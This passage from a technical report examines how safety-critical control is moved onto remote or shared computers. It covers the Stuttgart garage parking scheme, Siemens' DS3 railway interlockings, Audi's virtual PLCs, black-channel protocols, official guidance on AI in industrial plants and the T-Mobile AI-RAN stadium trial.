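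The site also has a fixed boundary. The VDA wants sensors to cover the driving area without blind spots, and staff to keep it lit and clear of obstacles. An operator can also keep pedestrians out with gates and barriers. A city can't guarantee any of this on its streets. The Stuttgart approval covers only one garage and a short list of car models, so every new site needs its own check of the assumptions.

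The private network matters less than it seems, because the VDA's preferred Wi-Fi band is open to anyone and visitors' phones use it too. Interference would make the cars stop more often but would not make them unsafe. The site owner's main advantage is that it can add access points until the stops become rare, whereas a car on the road depends on the coverage that mobile operators provide.

This works because stopping is nearly always safe. The car is empty and slow, there is little traffic behind it, and someone from the garage can walk over and move it. If the garage's computers crash, every car stops, which delays people waiting for theirs. The exception is a fire, when operators may want to move cars away from escape routes. The command to do so needs the same link and computers, so if those have failed, staff may have to move the cars by hand.

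On a ring road, a car that braked at full force whenever a message arrived a tenth of a second late would cause collisions. Many cars stopping in live lanes, as happened in Wuhan, is also dangerous. To work on roads, the garage system would need software in each car that can see and drive by itself for at least a few minutes.

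## Safety controllers on shared computers in railways and factories

The companies behind the Stuttgart garage have not published their safety case. Railway engineers have been more open about theirs, and they have long sent safety commands to equipment remotely. Their remote software is conventional, and assessors have accepted such software at SIL 4, the strictest integrity level, on off-the-shelf computers not designed for safety work.

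### Eight copies of an interlocking at Achau

An interlocking is a system that prevents a signaller from sending trains into a collision. It allows a green signal only if the points ahead are in position, the track is clear and no other train has a conflicting route. Suppliers traditionally built special computers for this job, and railways then had to find spare parts for decades.

*The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (Steffens and Valvoda, 2021) describes how Siemens Mobility replaced such a computer at Achau, a station south of Vienna. DS3 is a layer of software between an ordinary computer and the interlocking program. At Achau, it runs on two industrial computers with a hardened version of Windows, and each computer runs four copies of the interlocking program.

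A safety clock starts a new cycle every 200 milliseconds. The copies work in parallel on separate processor cores, and a voter compares their results and sends the agreed result to the computers that operate the signals and points. If one copy disagrees, DS3 stops, restarts and resynchronises it while the others keep running, and the voter adjusts to the number of copies still running. Both computers have a clock and a voter, so either can take over if the other fails.

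This design is workable because the system has a safe state. When a voter can't establish a trustworthy result, it can withhold its output, and the signals can turn red. Trains then stop on track that the system has reserved for them, which is much safer than stopping in a lane of the Wuhan ring road.

Siemens kept the interlocking program unchanged. The program had evolved over 30 years and had already been moved to new hardware once, so the engineers could run the existing test cases on the old and new platforms and show that it behaved identically. For tests at the station, they put the new computers next to the old one and moved the network cables across. The field trials started in December 2018, according to Railway Gazette.

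Achau switched to the new system on 14 November 2020. For the first four days, staff ran trains under special procedures that did not rely on it, and from 18 November it had full responsibility for safety. According to Global Railway Review's *ÖBB and Siemens Mobility first digital interlocking architecture in operation*, this was the first approval of a SIL 4 interlocking on off-the-shelf hardware.

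Daily checks had found nothing irregular when Steffens and Valvoda's article went to press about half a year later. That is reassuring about the installation but is almost no evidence that it meets SIL 4, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 11,000 years. The case for SIL 4 therefore has to come from the design.

### Why identical copies are not enough

Suppose an ordinary computer produces a wrong output once in 10,000 hours, or roughly once a year. Two unrelated computers will almost never produce the same wrong output in the same 200 milliseconds, so a voter catches nearly all independent errors.

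The voter cannot catch errors that affect both computers in the same way. If 1% of errors do so, it passes a wrong output once in a million hours, which is 100 times the maximum rate for SIL 4. To meet the limit, no more than 1 error in 10,000 may be shared. Two identical computers running identical software are unlikely to achieve that, since a flaw in the processor or the compiler would affect both.

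DS3 therefore runs the program in at least two differently built emulators, which are programs that imitate a processor. The emulators differ in their arithmetic operations, memory management and self-tests. A fault in the underlying hardware should then produce different wrong results, which the voter can detect.

This diversity protects only against errors in how the computers execute the interlocking rules. All eight copies apply the same rules, so if one rule were wrong, they would all produce the same dangerous output and the voter would pass it. Confidence in the rules comes from reviews, tests and the program's long service.

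### Arithmetic that exposes its own errors

Coded processing is another way to detect calculation errors, and it can work even on a single processor. The software stores each number in a coded form so that a correct calculation produces a result with a predictable pattern. French engineers used this method in a train control system that entered service on a Paris suburban line in 1989.

In a simple version, the software multiplies every value by a constant, here 97, and adds a small signature that belongs to that variable. To add 5 and 7, it works with these numbers:

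| | Plain value | Signature | Coded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 11 | 5 × 97 + 11 = 496 |
| Second number | 7 | 23 | 7 × 97 + 23 = 702 |
| Sum | 12 | 34 | 1,198 |

Dividing 1,198 by 97 leaves a remainder of 34, which is the sum of the two signatures. Engineers can work out this expected remainder before the program runs, because it does not depend on the values. If a memory fault changes 1,198 to 1,199, the remainder is 35 and the check fails.

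With signatures, the check also detects when the processor has used the wrong variable. Suppose the processor fetches a 3 with signature 40, coded as 331, instead of the 7. The sum is then 827 and the remainder is 51. Without signatures, the sum would have been 776, an exact multiple of 97, so the check would have missed the error. Adding the cycle number to every code allows the check to detect old data in the same way.

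Real systems use a much larger constant, because the chance that a random error passes the check is about one divided by the constant. The receiving device can do the checking, so nobody has to trust the computer that did the calculation. The calculation is slower, because every operation becomes several.

Siemens has long used a related method in its safety controllers for factories. The processor runs the safety program twice, the second time with inverted inputs and the opposite operations. If the rule is "run the motor if the gate is closed and the button is pressed", the second calculation is "stop the motor if the gate is open or the button is not pressed". The two answers must be opposites. A circuit stuck at "yes" will eventually produce the same answer to both calculations, and the controller then switches the motor off.

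### From the station to the data centre

The Achau project showed that SIL 4 software can run on untrusted hardware, but the computers were in the station, so it did not show that the software can run far away. Siemens had exhibited a version spread between Berlin and Munich at a trade fair in 2014, but in 2021 it still listed operation across several sites and on virtual machines as future work.

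Austrian trains already receive safety-critical permissions from a computer in another city. They use Level 2 of ETCS, the European train control system, in which a radio block centre calculates how far each train may go and radios it that permission. Siemens reports that the centre for the lines around Linz and Wels is in Vienna, about 150 kilometres away. Under an agreement with the Austrian railway ÖBB, 21 such centres are due by 2038, all using DS3. When the Linz section opened, the computer connecting the centre to the interlockings already used DS3.

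A lost connection is less urgent for these trains than for the cars in the garage. In the garage, a car's permission to drive expires after a second because a pedestrian may walk into the lane. A train's permission normally extends to a particular point on the track, and the interlocking keeps that stretch free for it. The train can therefore continue safely through a short radio gap and stop at the end of its permission if the link has not returned. A car on a public road cannot get such permission because no authority can reserve the street ahead.

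More recent projects have brought the computing closer to a cloud. Siemens' *World Premiere* announced a demonstration of metro operation in Singapore, with safety functions on standard hardware in a signalling data centre. Siemens' *A first for Germany* describes a later trial, in 2026, in which a DS3 interlocking on standard computers controls the tram tunnel under Rostock's main station. Both documents come from the supplier, and neither gives failure figures.

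Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, wants to run interlocking programs from several suppliers on shared servers. It studied the idea with Siemens in 2021. *SIL4 Data Center*, from the railway's digital programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes a few data centres in separate places that could move applications between them. A second study, summarised in the programme's *SIL4 Cloud*, found the approach generally feasible. The current project, Cloud4Rail, was due to hold a field demonstration in 2026. In May of that year, the programme's *Cloud4Rail* (2026) described the project as being in technology pilots.

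Shared servers need a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. *The virtualisation of safety architectures in Control Command and Signalling* (Ansar and Wissmann, 2026) compares two ways of fitting it into a safety case for functions up to SIL 4.

| | Certified hypervisor | Ordinary hypervisor with a safety layer above it |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects hardware faults | The hypervisor and other layers | The safety layer supplied with the application |
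| Separation between programs | Guaranteed in memory and time | Weaker, so a fault may spread |
| Timing | Upper limits are possible | No guarantee, so the safety layer must catch delays |
| Updating the hypervisor | Needs strict control and new evidence | Needs less safety work |
| Existing interlocking programs | Need a major redesign | Need little change |
| Main risk | Dependence on one supplier | A complex safety layer that could become a single point of failure |

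Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company plans to pursue the ordinary hypervisor for trackside equipment, mainly because existing programs come with a safety layer. Ansar and Wissmann think a certified hypervisor may suit computers on trains, where timing is stricter, and new suppliers that have no safety layer of their own.

An ordinary hypervisor is also the only realistic option for a server that somebody else runs, because a cloud company updates its software frequently and is unlikely to seek approval from a railway's assessor each time. DS3 still relies on two separate physical cores, and a hypervisor can hide which physical hardware a program is using. Ansar and Wissmann's design therefore adds a small component that gives the safety layer direct access to selected hardware parameters. That component belongs in the safety case. A public cloud may not offer its customers such access.

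Deutsche Bahn intends to use its own data centre. Cloud4Rail is still investigating common-cause failures, among other topics. A second data centre would not help against one such failure, a faulty update that reaches both. Even if every signal turned red as designed, hundreds of trains might be left standing between stations.

### Audi's virtual controllers

Factories are also moving their machine controllers to servers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors. A fail-safe PLC also handles safety functions, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate. It has normally been a special device in a cabinet near the machine.

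A virtual PLC is the same controller running as a program on a server. MarkLines' *Audi Böllinger Höfe plant upgrades production with virtual PLC technology* reports that Audi runs Siemens' version on a server platform called Edge Cloud 4 Production at that German plant. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Audi are taking the shop floor to the next level* (2025), Audi can manage the controllers centrally, and engineers program them with the tools they already know. The safety inspection organisation TÜV has certified the fail-safe model, the S7-1500V F, which Siemens calls the first of its kind on the market.

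Technology Magazine (2025) reports that Siemens had to prove that the safety system keeps operating through network disruptions and computing failures. No program keeps running on a server that has lost power, so the protection has to continue even when the program stops. In a typical installation, the modules that switch the motors sit at the machine and cut the power when valid messages stop arriving. The last step of the safety function therefore remains local and is simple enough to verify.

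The certificate covers the controller, not a finished production line. A plant that uses the controller must still calculate how quickly each machine stops, which depends on the plant's own network. It is unclear which safety functions at Audi run on the fail-safe model.

According to Siemens, Audi also uses Siemens' edge software to bring AI models to the shop floor. AI models and conventional software can therefore run on related infrastructure. If a model took so much computing time that a safety controller responded late, the machine would stop, which would be safe but expensive. If 50 machines shared a server, they could all stop at once.

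### What the black channel allows, and what delay costs

These controllers can use ordinary networks because the safety case treats the link as a black channel. The standard IEC 61784-3 describes how to do this in factories, and EN 50159 is a similar standard for railways. Besides the sequence numbers, time limits and checksums described in the first section, each message carries the identity of its sender and receiver, which prevents a machine from obeying a command meant for another.

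IEC 61784-3 recommends that the communication link account for no more than about 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. SIL 3 allows one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, so the link's share is one in a billion hours. A randomly corrupted message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion times, so the link stays within its share only if the receiver gets no more than about four corrupted messages an hour. If more arrive, the receiver has to bring the machine to a safe state, even if its checksum has caught every error so far.

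An unreliable network can therefore be safe, provided that the machine can stop. This also applies to newer types of connection. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Communication Protocols for On-Premise SIL4 Cloud in Railways* proposes a way to carry safety-critical railway messages over general-purpose messaging software from other industries.

Delay does affect safety, and PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol from the IEC 61784-3 family, provides a formula for it:

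safety function response time = sum of all worst-case delays + the largest value of (watchdog time − worst-case delay)

The sum covers every part of the chain from the sensor to the drive. The last term allows for one failure. If a link goes silent, the machine detects this only when that link's watchdog expires, so the calculation replaces the link's normal worst case with its watchdog time. The average delay is not included, so a network that is nearly always fast brings no benefit unless the engineers are also willing to set a short watchdog.

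ISO 13855 converts the response time into a distance between the protective sensor's detection zone and the dangerous machine. In its familiar form, the formula is:

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + an allowance for reaching past the sensor

The standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 16 centimetres to the required distance. The example assumes a robot guarded by a laser scanner near the floor, for which the allowance is 1.2 metres, and a stopping time of 300 milliseconds once the robot's drive receives the command. The delays in the table are illustrative.

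| | Controller beside the machine | Controller on a remote server | Remote server, long watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, controller and drive | 70 ms | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Two network links, worst case | 2 × 10 ms | 2 × 30 ms | 2 × 30 ms |
| Watchdog on each link | 50 ms | 150 ms | 500 ms |
| Added for one failure | 40 ms | 120 ms | 470 ms |
| Response time | 130 ms | 250 ms | 600 ms |
| Response plus stopping | 430 ms | 550 ms | 900 ms |
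| Required distance | 1.89 m | 2.08 m | 2.64 m |

Moving the controller takes up 19 centimetres, which most factories could probably spare. The long watchdog takes up another 56 centimetres. An engineer might choose it to avoid spurious stops on a wireless link, but a robot cell with a ten-metre open side would then lose another 5.6 square metres of floor. On a public mobile network, where the factory does not control the delays, the watchdog might have to be longer still.

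The formula allows for only one failure at a time. This assumption needs more scrutiny when the controller is remote, because the sensor's link and the drive's link have separate watchdogs but may share a radio cell or a server. If congestion delayed both links to just under 500 milliseconds, neither watchdog would expire, and the response would take 1,070 milliseconds instead of 600. A person could then be 75 centimetres closer than the calculation assumed. Designers could include the margin for both links in the calculation, or use a single time limit from the sensor to the drive, as the garage does with its one-second permission.

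A learned model in the chain would add its computing time to the same sum. The 145 milliseconds that Parsa and colleagues modelled for a vision-language-action model would add 23 centimetres to the distance, though that would not be the main problem.

### A wrong answer, correctly computed

Voting, diverse channels, coded processing and the black channel show that a computer ran its program correctly and that the result arrived intact. For an interlocking, this is nearly the whole safety argument, because engineers can write down what a correct result is. The rule that no two trains may have conflicting routes is short, and reviewers can check the program against it.

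Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a person in a camera image. Developers train a model on examples because they can't specify the task exactly, so they have no exact specification to check the result against. Suppose a camera model fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet. Eight copies of the model will all classify the area as empty. The coded arithmetic will detect no errors in the multiplications, and the black channel will deliver the wrong answer intact, so the robot will start moving.

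The methods help little with such errors. A model that misses a person in 1 image out of 1,000 and processes ten images a second makes 36 such errors in every hour that somebody is in view. The computer in the earlier example made one hardware error a year, and preventing it would not reduce the 36 errors an hour.

Large models also fit these methods poorly. A voter is simplest when the correct copies give identical results, but graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different results. Developers of large language models usually add randomness on purpose. Engineers can remove the randomness, fix the order of the calculation or let the voter accept small differences. They would still have to run at least two copies, which for the large driving model in the New York study would take about 6,000 TOPS instead of 3,000.

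A system can also take a vote between different models, but their errors are unlikely to be independent. A crouching figure in poor light is hard for any camera model to detect, and models trained on similar images tend to share weaknesses. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and share 10% of their misses, the pair still misses 1 in 10,000, only ten times better than one model alone. Combining different kinds of sensors should help more, since a laser scanner can detect a person regardless of clothing or lighting.

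The established methods are still useful for learned components because they can show that the server ran the approved version of the model on the current image, without a calculation error. This removes one group of failures from the safety case. The remaining question is whether the model is good enough, which the committees writing standards for AI are trying to answer.

A plant can also keep the model out of the safety function. A remote model could plan a robot's movements while a laser scanner and a certified controller, possibly on the same server, stop the robot whenever somebody comes too close. The model's errors then cause delays and damaged parts. This arrangement fails if the safety program uses the model's output as an input. If the model estimates that a person is 3 metres away when the real distance is 1 metre, a certified controller will calculate correctly from the wrong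 distance and let the robot continue.

### Official advice for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, gave similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The agencies do not appear to have revised it since.

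The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which might mislead an operator. They add that AI systems may not meet the safety certification that such plants require.

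The sentence appears in a table of risks, not as a formal rule, and "such as" leaves unclear whether it also covers a small model trained to recognise one kind of fault. Elsewhere, the agencies list uses of AI at each level of a plant, including a lightweight model on a local controller that helps maintain a known safe state. So they probably do not object to every learned component near a safety function. The warning is clearest for large general-purpose models, which they say usually work on business networks with data exported from the plant.

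The agencies also recommend that operators ask whether a product can work on the premises or without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and have a way to return to it or to manual control. The agencies warn that cloud systems may add delay and that AI may not meet strict timing requirements, which matters most when the AI takes an active part in control.

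They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and gives it no permanent access to the plant. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, because a person can read the prediction and schedule the work. A remote model that steers a machine needs a continuous path for its commands into the plant, and an attacker could use the same path. The black channel offers limited protection against such an attack, because its ordinary checksums detect accidental errors but not messages forged by someone who can calculate a valid checksum.

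CISA and its partners want people involved in critical decisions and hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they acknowledge that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice. Human approval works for a decision that can wait ten minutes, but a worker who will reach the robot in half a second still needs an automatic safety function.

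The agencies expect staff who rely heavily on AI to lose the skills they need to run the plant manually when it fails, and recommend training people to check its output with other sensors or their own senses. A safety case that names manual operation as the fallback would therefore need evidence that enough people on each shift can still run the plant by hand, such as records of regular drills with the AI switched off.

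## AI inference in the mobile network: the Los Angeles stadium trial

Audi runs its virtual controllers in its own plant, and Deutsche Bahn intends to use its own data centre. Mobile operators, by contrast, want to run other companies' AI models on the computers that run the 5G network. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA and Nokia publicised a trial with T-Mobile at Dignity Health Sports Park, LA Galaxy's soccer stadium in Los Angeles. One installation there runs the radio network, analyses video of the car parks and hosts AI models for robots that talk to fans.

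The remote AI is a learned component in both uses. As the companies describe them, neither use controls a machine that could easily hurt somebody, so the trial provides little evidence about safety. The trial matters because operators and their suppliers want to host AI for vehicles in the same way.

### What runs where

T-Mobile provides the service, and Nokia supplies the 5G software. AI models run on the NVIDIA Aerial RAN Computer, a server with graphics processors for mobile networks (Velayutham, 2026, *NVIDIA Advances Wireless Networks as Platforms for Physical AI*). Vaidio's software counts vehicles, maps how full the car parks are, and looks for blocked emergency lanes and cars driving the wrong way. Staff can also search the video in ordinary language (Technuter, 2026, *Nokia and NVIDIA validate AI-RAN*).

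The robots come from Serve Robotics, best known for pavement delivery robots. They chat with visitors and play sports quizzes, according to Evertiq's *Nokia och Nvidia testar AI-RAN för fysisk AI på T-Mobiles nät* (2026).

| Task | Software | Where it runs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio connection | Nokia's 5G software | Edge server | Devices on that network lose their link |
| Car-park video | Vaidio's vision models, learned | Edge server | Staff lose counts and alerts |
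| Robots' perception and speech | NVIDIA's models, learned | Edge server | The conversation stops |
| Robots' driving | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on what the robot can do alone |

The last row matters most for safety. Velayutham mentions the remote models only in connection with conversation, but Evertiq reports that the robots' perception AI runs at the network edge. A late answer could cause a collision with a fan if that perception also guided the wheels, but would only cause a pause in the conversation if it just helped the robot recognise the person it was talking to.

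The car-park alerts are advice to staff, but they could become safety-related if the venue relied on the software to monitor the emergency lanes and stopped patrolling them. An ambulance driver might then be the first to find a blocked lane that the model had missed.

### One speed comparison

NVIDIA's only performance figure for the stadium is a ratio. Velayutham writes that the robots converse with fans "nearly 2x faster" than they would with the models in the cloud. Evertiq reports Nokia's figure as twice as fast. Neither account includes a response time in milliseconds, the number of conversations or the location of the cloud server. The claim would fit a fall from 2 seconds to 1 or from 200 milliseconds to 100.

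The shorter distance probably explains only part of the gain. In their braking simulation, Sharma and colleagues took 22 milliseconds as a typical network round trip to the cloud. Removing that delay would halve the response time only if the total had been 44 milliseconds, and a robot that has to recognise speech, compose a reply and start speaking will usually need much longer. Either each exchange crossed the network many times, or the edge server also computed faster or had a shorter queue than the cloud server. A cloud company could match the edge server's computing speed and queue length.

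Nokia also says that the robots can use larger models than would fit on board, and that the video pilot keeps its data on site and does not use facial recognition. Neither Velayutham nor Evertiq reports how many messages went missing, how long the slowest responses took, or what the robots did when somebody switched off the server.

Technuter's headline says the companies "validate" AI-RAN, a word safety engineers use for evidence that a system meets the needs of its intended use. Evertiq reports that Ankur Kapoor, who runs T-Mobile's network, described the work more modestly, as a way to evaluate the technology in a real environment. A week earlier, *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end* (De Looper, 2026) reported that T-Mobile had promised another test without naming any targets. It is unclear whether the stadium was that test. A trial without targets set in advance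 cannot fail, so its success is weaker evidence. The companies also have a financial tie. *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in* (Blackman, 2026) notes that NVIDIA had invested a billion dollars in Nokia about a year earlier.

Another pilot Velayutham describes is more relevant to safety because a remote learned model influences where machines go. The start-up Highway 9 Networks runs NVIDIA's models beside a private 5G network at a large American car factory, where they help mobile robots plan routes beyond predefined paths. Velayutham doesn't say what stops these robots when a person steps in front of them. If a separate laser scanner and controller do, a bad route only delays the robots.

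### Radio and AI on the same processors

A radio access network (RAN) connects phones to the operator's core network. It consists of antennas, radios and the computers that turn radio signals into data. Operators have mostly used purpose-built hardware for those computers. In an AI-RAN, the radio software runs on processors that can also run AI models.

The main difficulty is that radio processing and AI inference have very different deadlines. On common 5G frequencies, the base station handles traffic in slots of half a millisecond, and the next slot arrives whether or not it has finished the last. An AI model may need tens or hundreds of milliseconds for one answer. If a model occupied the processor for 20 milliseconds, the base station would fall 40 slots behind.

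The operator can avoid this with a fixed split, which reserves part of each processor for radio and part for AI. Neither can then delay the other, but the radio's part is mostly idle outside busy hours. Flexible sharing lets AI use that idle part until radio traffic rises. Giving radio priority is sensible because the network needs it to deliver the AI model's answers.

*AI-RAN Platform and Infrastructure Orchestrator*, a white paper from an industry group called the AI-RAN Alliance, describes the software that makes these choices. Its use cases include placing each task within given constraints, reallocating computing power as demand changes, and running AI work for outside customers. They also include interrupting or prioritising tasks according to service-level agreements, the contracts in which a provider promises a customer a certain quality of service. A contract could therefore determine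 whether a robot's request or a video search gives way when the server is full, so the engineers who write the robot's safety case would need to see it.

Ericsson's *AI-RAN Orchestration*, a white paper written with SoftBank, describes allocating computing power dynamically between radio-related work and other AI at the edge. In its example, the radio-related work is the AI that helps manage the network.

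*The Interplay of AI-and-RAN* (2025) simulates processors shared between AI and radio work, with scheduling software that gives radio work priority. The software met nearly 99% of the radio's requests for computing power while keeping the hardware fully busy, so slightly more than 1 request in 100 went unmet. These requests are not messages to cars, so the figure does not translate into a rate of lost messages. But the result suggests that a fully used server has no spare capacity for unexpected demand. A safety case that relied on timely answers would also have to cover the scheduling software.

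Sharing a server with the radio network could delay answers to the robots during a match. Suppose the stadium's server could answer 100 requests a second if it ran nothing else. The radio network uses a fifth of that capacity on a quiet weekday, leaving 80 requests a second for the robots, and three fifths during a match, leaving 40. Ten robots that each send five requests a second need 50 answers a second, so they get prompt answers on the weekday but face a growing queue during the match.

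The crowd also fills the radio uplink, so radio and server delays rise together. A tester who timed the robots in an empty stadium would miss both increases.

Commercial incentives make this harder to avoid. Rob Hughes of the network supplier 1Finity argues in de Looper (2026), *1Finity*, that better radio performance will not pay for AI-RAN, and that operators should sell underused computing power to businesses. But that power is spare only when radio traffic is low. A safety function needs computing power that the operator cannot take back, and reserving it removes much of the saving from sharing.

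### What operators promise

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, defines the terms for such promises.

**End-to-end latency** is the time from when a sender transmits a message until the receiver has it correctly. A latency target sets a maximum for this time. The target covers only communication, so the time a model takes to compute its answer is additional.

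**Communication service availability** is the share of required service time during which the network delivers the service at the agreed quality. At 99.999%, the service may be down for about 5.3 minutes a year.

**Survival time** is how long an application can keep running when an expected message does not arrive. In the VDA's garage scheme it can be as short as 20 milliseconds, because a permission may let the car drive for only 120 milliseconds and a new one comes every 100 milliseconds.

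3GPP treats the service as unavailable if a message is still missing after the maximum latency and the survival time have both passed. For mobile robots in factories, it asks for more than 99.9999% availability and sets the survival time equal to the interval between messages. Such a robot can keep operating after a single lost message, and that loss need not count as downtime.

A service-level promise resembles a safety integrity level because both are stated as very small failure rates. IEC 61508 sets SIL 4 at one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for a safety function that a plant needs less than once a year. A machine that depends on ten messages a second is in continuous use, so the standard's hourly limits apply instead, even if its network loses only 1 message in 100,000 and so seems to meet the per-demand figure. The rate of lost messages is also a different measure from the rate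 at which a safety function fails.

| | Service-level promise | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A service, usually averaged over a month or a year | One safety function |
| An outage stops every machine safely | Counts against the promise | Not a dangerous failure |
| A wrong answer arrives on time | Promise kept | Possibly a dangerous failure |
| Evidence | Network records, mostly after the fact | Analysis, development methods and tests before use |
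| If the provider misses it | Usually a refund | The safety case no longer holds |

### Ten messages a second

If a machine receives ten messages a second and the network delivers 99.999% of them in time, an average of 0.36 of the 36,000 messages each hour will arrive late or not at all. That is one failure every 2.8 hours. If these failures are independent, the chance that two particular consecutive messages both fail is 1 in 10 billion. Two in a row would therefore fail about 3.6 times in a million hours, and three in a row about 3.6 times in 100 billion hours.

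An engineer might therefore set the timeout at three messages and conclude that the network will almost never trigger it. Even if every timeout caused an accident, the accident rate would be well below the SIL 4 limit. The last column shows the results if 1 loss in 10 is followed by another and the total number of losses stays the same.

| Messages lost in a row | Independent losses | 1 loss in 10 followed by another |
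|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 2.8 hours | once in 2.8 hours |
| 2 | once in 32 years | once in 28 hours |
| 3 | once in 3 million years | once in 12 days |

Both columns meet the operator's promise of 99.999%, but so would a far worse pattern, a five-minute outage. A year contains about 316 million of these messages, so the network can lose about 3,160 of them and still meet the promise. A five-minute outage loses 3,000 messages in a row, which is within that limit if nothing else goes wrong that year.

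### Why losses come together

During a handover, when a moving vehicle switches from one radio cell to the next, its messages may be late or missing. Yan and colleagues found that these delay spikes recur even with little traffic. They also happen in particular places, so every vehicle on a route may lose its link at the same bend. Ericsson's trials with AT&T and MediaTek suggest that handovers can become faster and more reliable, according to Blackman (2026) in *Wednesday (telco diary)*. A shorter interruption could fit within the survival time, which would help more than a lower average delay.

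If congestion in a cell delays one message, it will probably delay the next one too, because the cell stays full for minutes or hours. A safety case based on the yearly average would hide the delays during a match or a traffic jam, when the machine also has the most people around it.

In a power cut, a mast stops working once its batteries run down. This may happen while cars are requesting help because traffic lights are out, as they did in San Francisco.

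In an AI-RAN, a faulty update to the shared server can disable the radio and the AI together. At the stadium, this could stop the robots and the car-park alerts at the same time. If no other mast covered the site, staff on the same mobile network could also lose the phone service they would use to sort out the problem.

An attacker can also cause long runs of lost messages by jamming the radio. Velayutham mentions that Unikie is developing software to detect jamming on Nokia and NVIDIA's AI-RAN. Detection helps the operator find the jammer, but messages are still lost in the meantime.

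With the black channel described earlier, the receiver notices when messages are lost, so the danger depends on what the machine can do next. Noticing three missing messages takes 0.3 seconds. A stadium robot at walking pace covers about 40 centimetres in that time and can then stop, so only a conversation is lost. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 8 metres and then still needs somebody or something to steer it out of the traffic. Even a network that fails once in 12 days is too unreliable for a car without on-board software that can do this, though it may be good enough for a car that has it.

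### Three designs for a roadside unit

The same choice arises for roadside units, which are computers that send information to passing vehicles, for instance about a pedestrian behind a bus. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, July 2026) presents a model that compares three ways of providing a roadside unit's AI. The cloud-only design uses a full-size AI model that is right 96% of the time. The edge-only design runs a compressed AI model in the roadside unit that is right 87% of the time, and the required minimum is 85%. The combined design uses the cloud and switches to the compressed model when the uplink fails. The switch takes 50 milliseconds.

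Bychkov scores each design from 0 to 1:

score = sum over all functions of: weight × tolerance × allowed recovery time ÷ (allowed + actual recovery time)

Tolerance is the share of the expected disturbances that a function can withstand. Fast answers have a weight of 0.3, accurate answers 0.6 and reports to the operator 0.1. In the combined design, accurate answers are allowed 0.5 seconds to recover and actually take 0.05 seconds, so they contribute 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 0.545. Fast answers and reports contribute their full 0.4, for a total of 0.945.

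| Design | Only uplink loss counted | Accuracy faults counted too |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Edge only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The edge-only design ranks first when uplink loss is the only fault counted, because it does not use the uplink. It ties with the cloud design when Bychkov adds faults such as model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. Its compressed model is only two percentage points above the required accuracy, and repairing it means retraining it elsewhere. Bychkov argues that a score is meaningless unless the designer states which disturbances it covers. Similarly, a safety case whose hazard list omits one kind of failure will favour the design most exposed to that failure.

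The numbers deserve less weight because Bychkov assumed them rather than measured them. The cloud-only design still scores 0.40 in an outage because it gets full marks for fast answers and for reports to the operator. It can provide neither with the uplink down, so its score should be close to zero. The combined design's recovery time also leaves out the time needed to detect that the link has failed. If detection took 300 milliseconds, the design's score would fall from 0.945 to about 0.75.

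The combined design also depends on the compressed model not making errors while the link is down. It is rated fully accurate because the cloud can correct the compressed model whenever the link is up. Heavy snow could change the scene enough to cause errors in the compressed model and cut the uplink on the same night, leaving the roadside unit with no good source of answers.

Even when the compressed model works as intended, it is wrong 13 times in 100. At ten answers a second, that would be 4,680 errors an hour, which may be acceptable for a warning service but not for a function that brakes the car.

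Bychkov also cites surveys for the view that safety-critical inference has to run locally. In this model, "local" means in the roadside unit, which for a car is a remote computer reached over a radio link. The model does not include that link.

### The operators' case and the case for on-board AI

In a release on Business Wire, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described mobile networks as the infrastructure that will let robots and autonomous vehicles "see, hear and act in real time". NVIDIA has written elsewhere that robots and cars "depend on AI-RAN", but at present they do not, since the robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco drove with on-board AI.

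The case for running AI in the mobile network is stronger than the slogans suggest. Operators already have buildings, power and fibre close to the machines, and iFeng's *英伟达联手诺基亚推进AI-RAN，T-Mobile完成全球首次商用网络通话* (2026) reports that nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa are building or expanding AI computing with NVIDIA's technology. Machines that use AI in the network could run larger models and save battery power. The AI-RAN Alliance's *AI-on-RAN* white paper promotes connections tailored to the needs of AI, for which operators could charge more.

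The best safety argument for running AI in the mobile network, which operators hardly make, is that one company can run both the radio and the server. That company can see both queues, so it can refuse a new vehicle before either is full and warn the others that capacity is about to drop. It can also sign one contract for the whole path from the antenna to the model and back. With a separate cloud company, the vehicle maker would need two contracts to get the same promise, and each supplier could blame the other for a late answer.

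The opposing view is that a vehicle must run on board all the inference it needs for driving. One reason is coverage, because a car crosses rural areas, tunnels, borders and several operators' networks, while a stadium robot stays in one place. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) conclude in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that edge systems need to be able to operate autonomously because links are unstable. Press reports described a similar position on remote assistance for Level 4 cars in China's approval draft.

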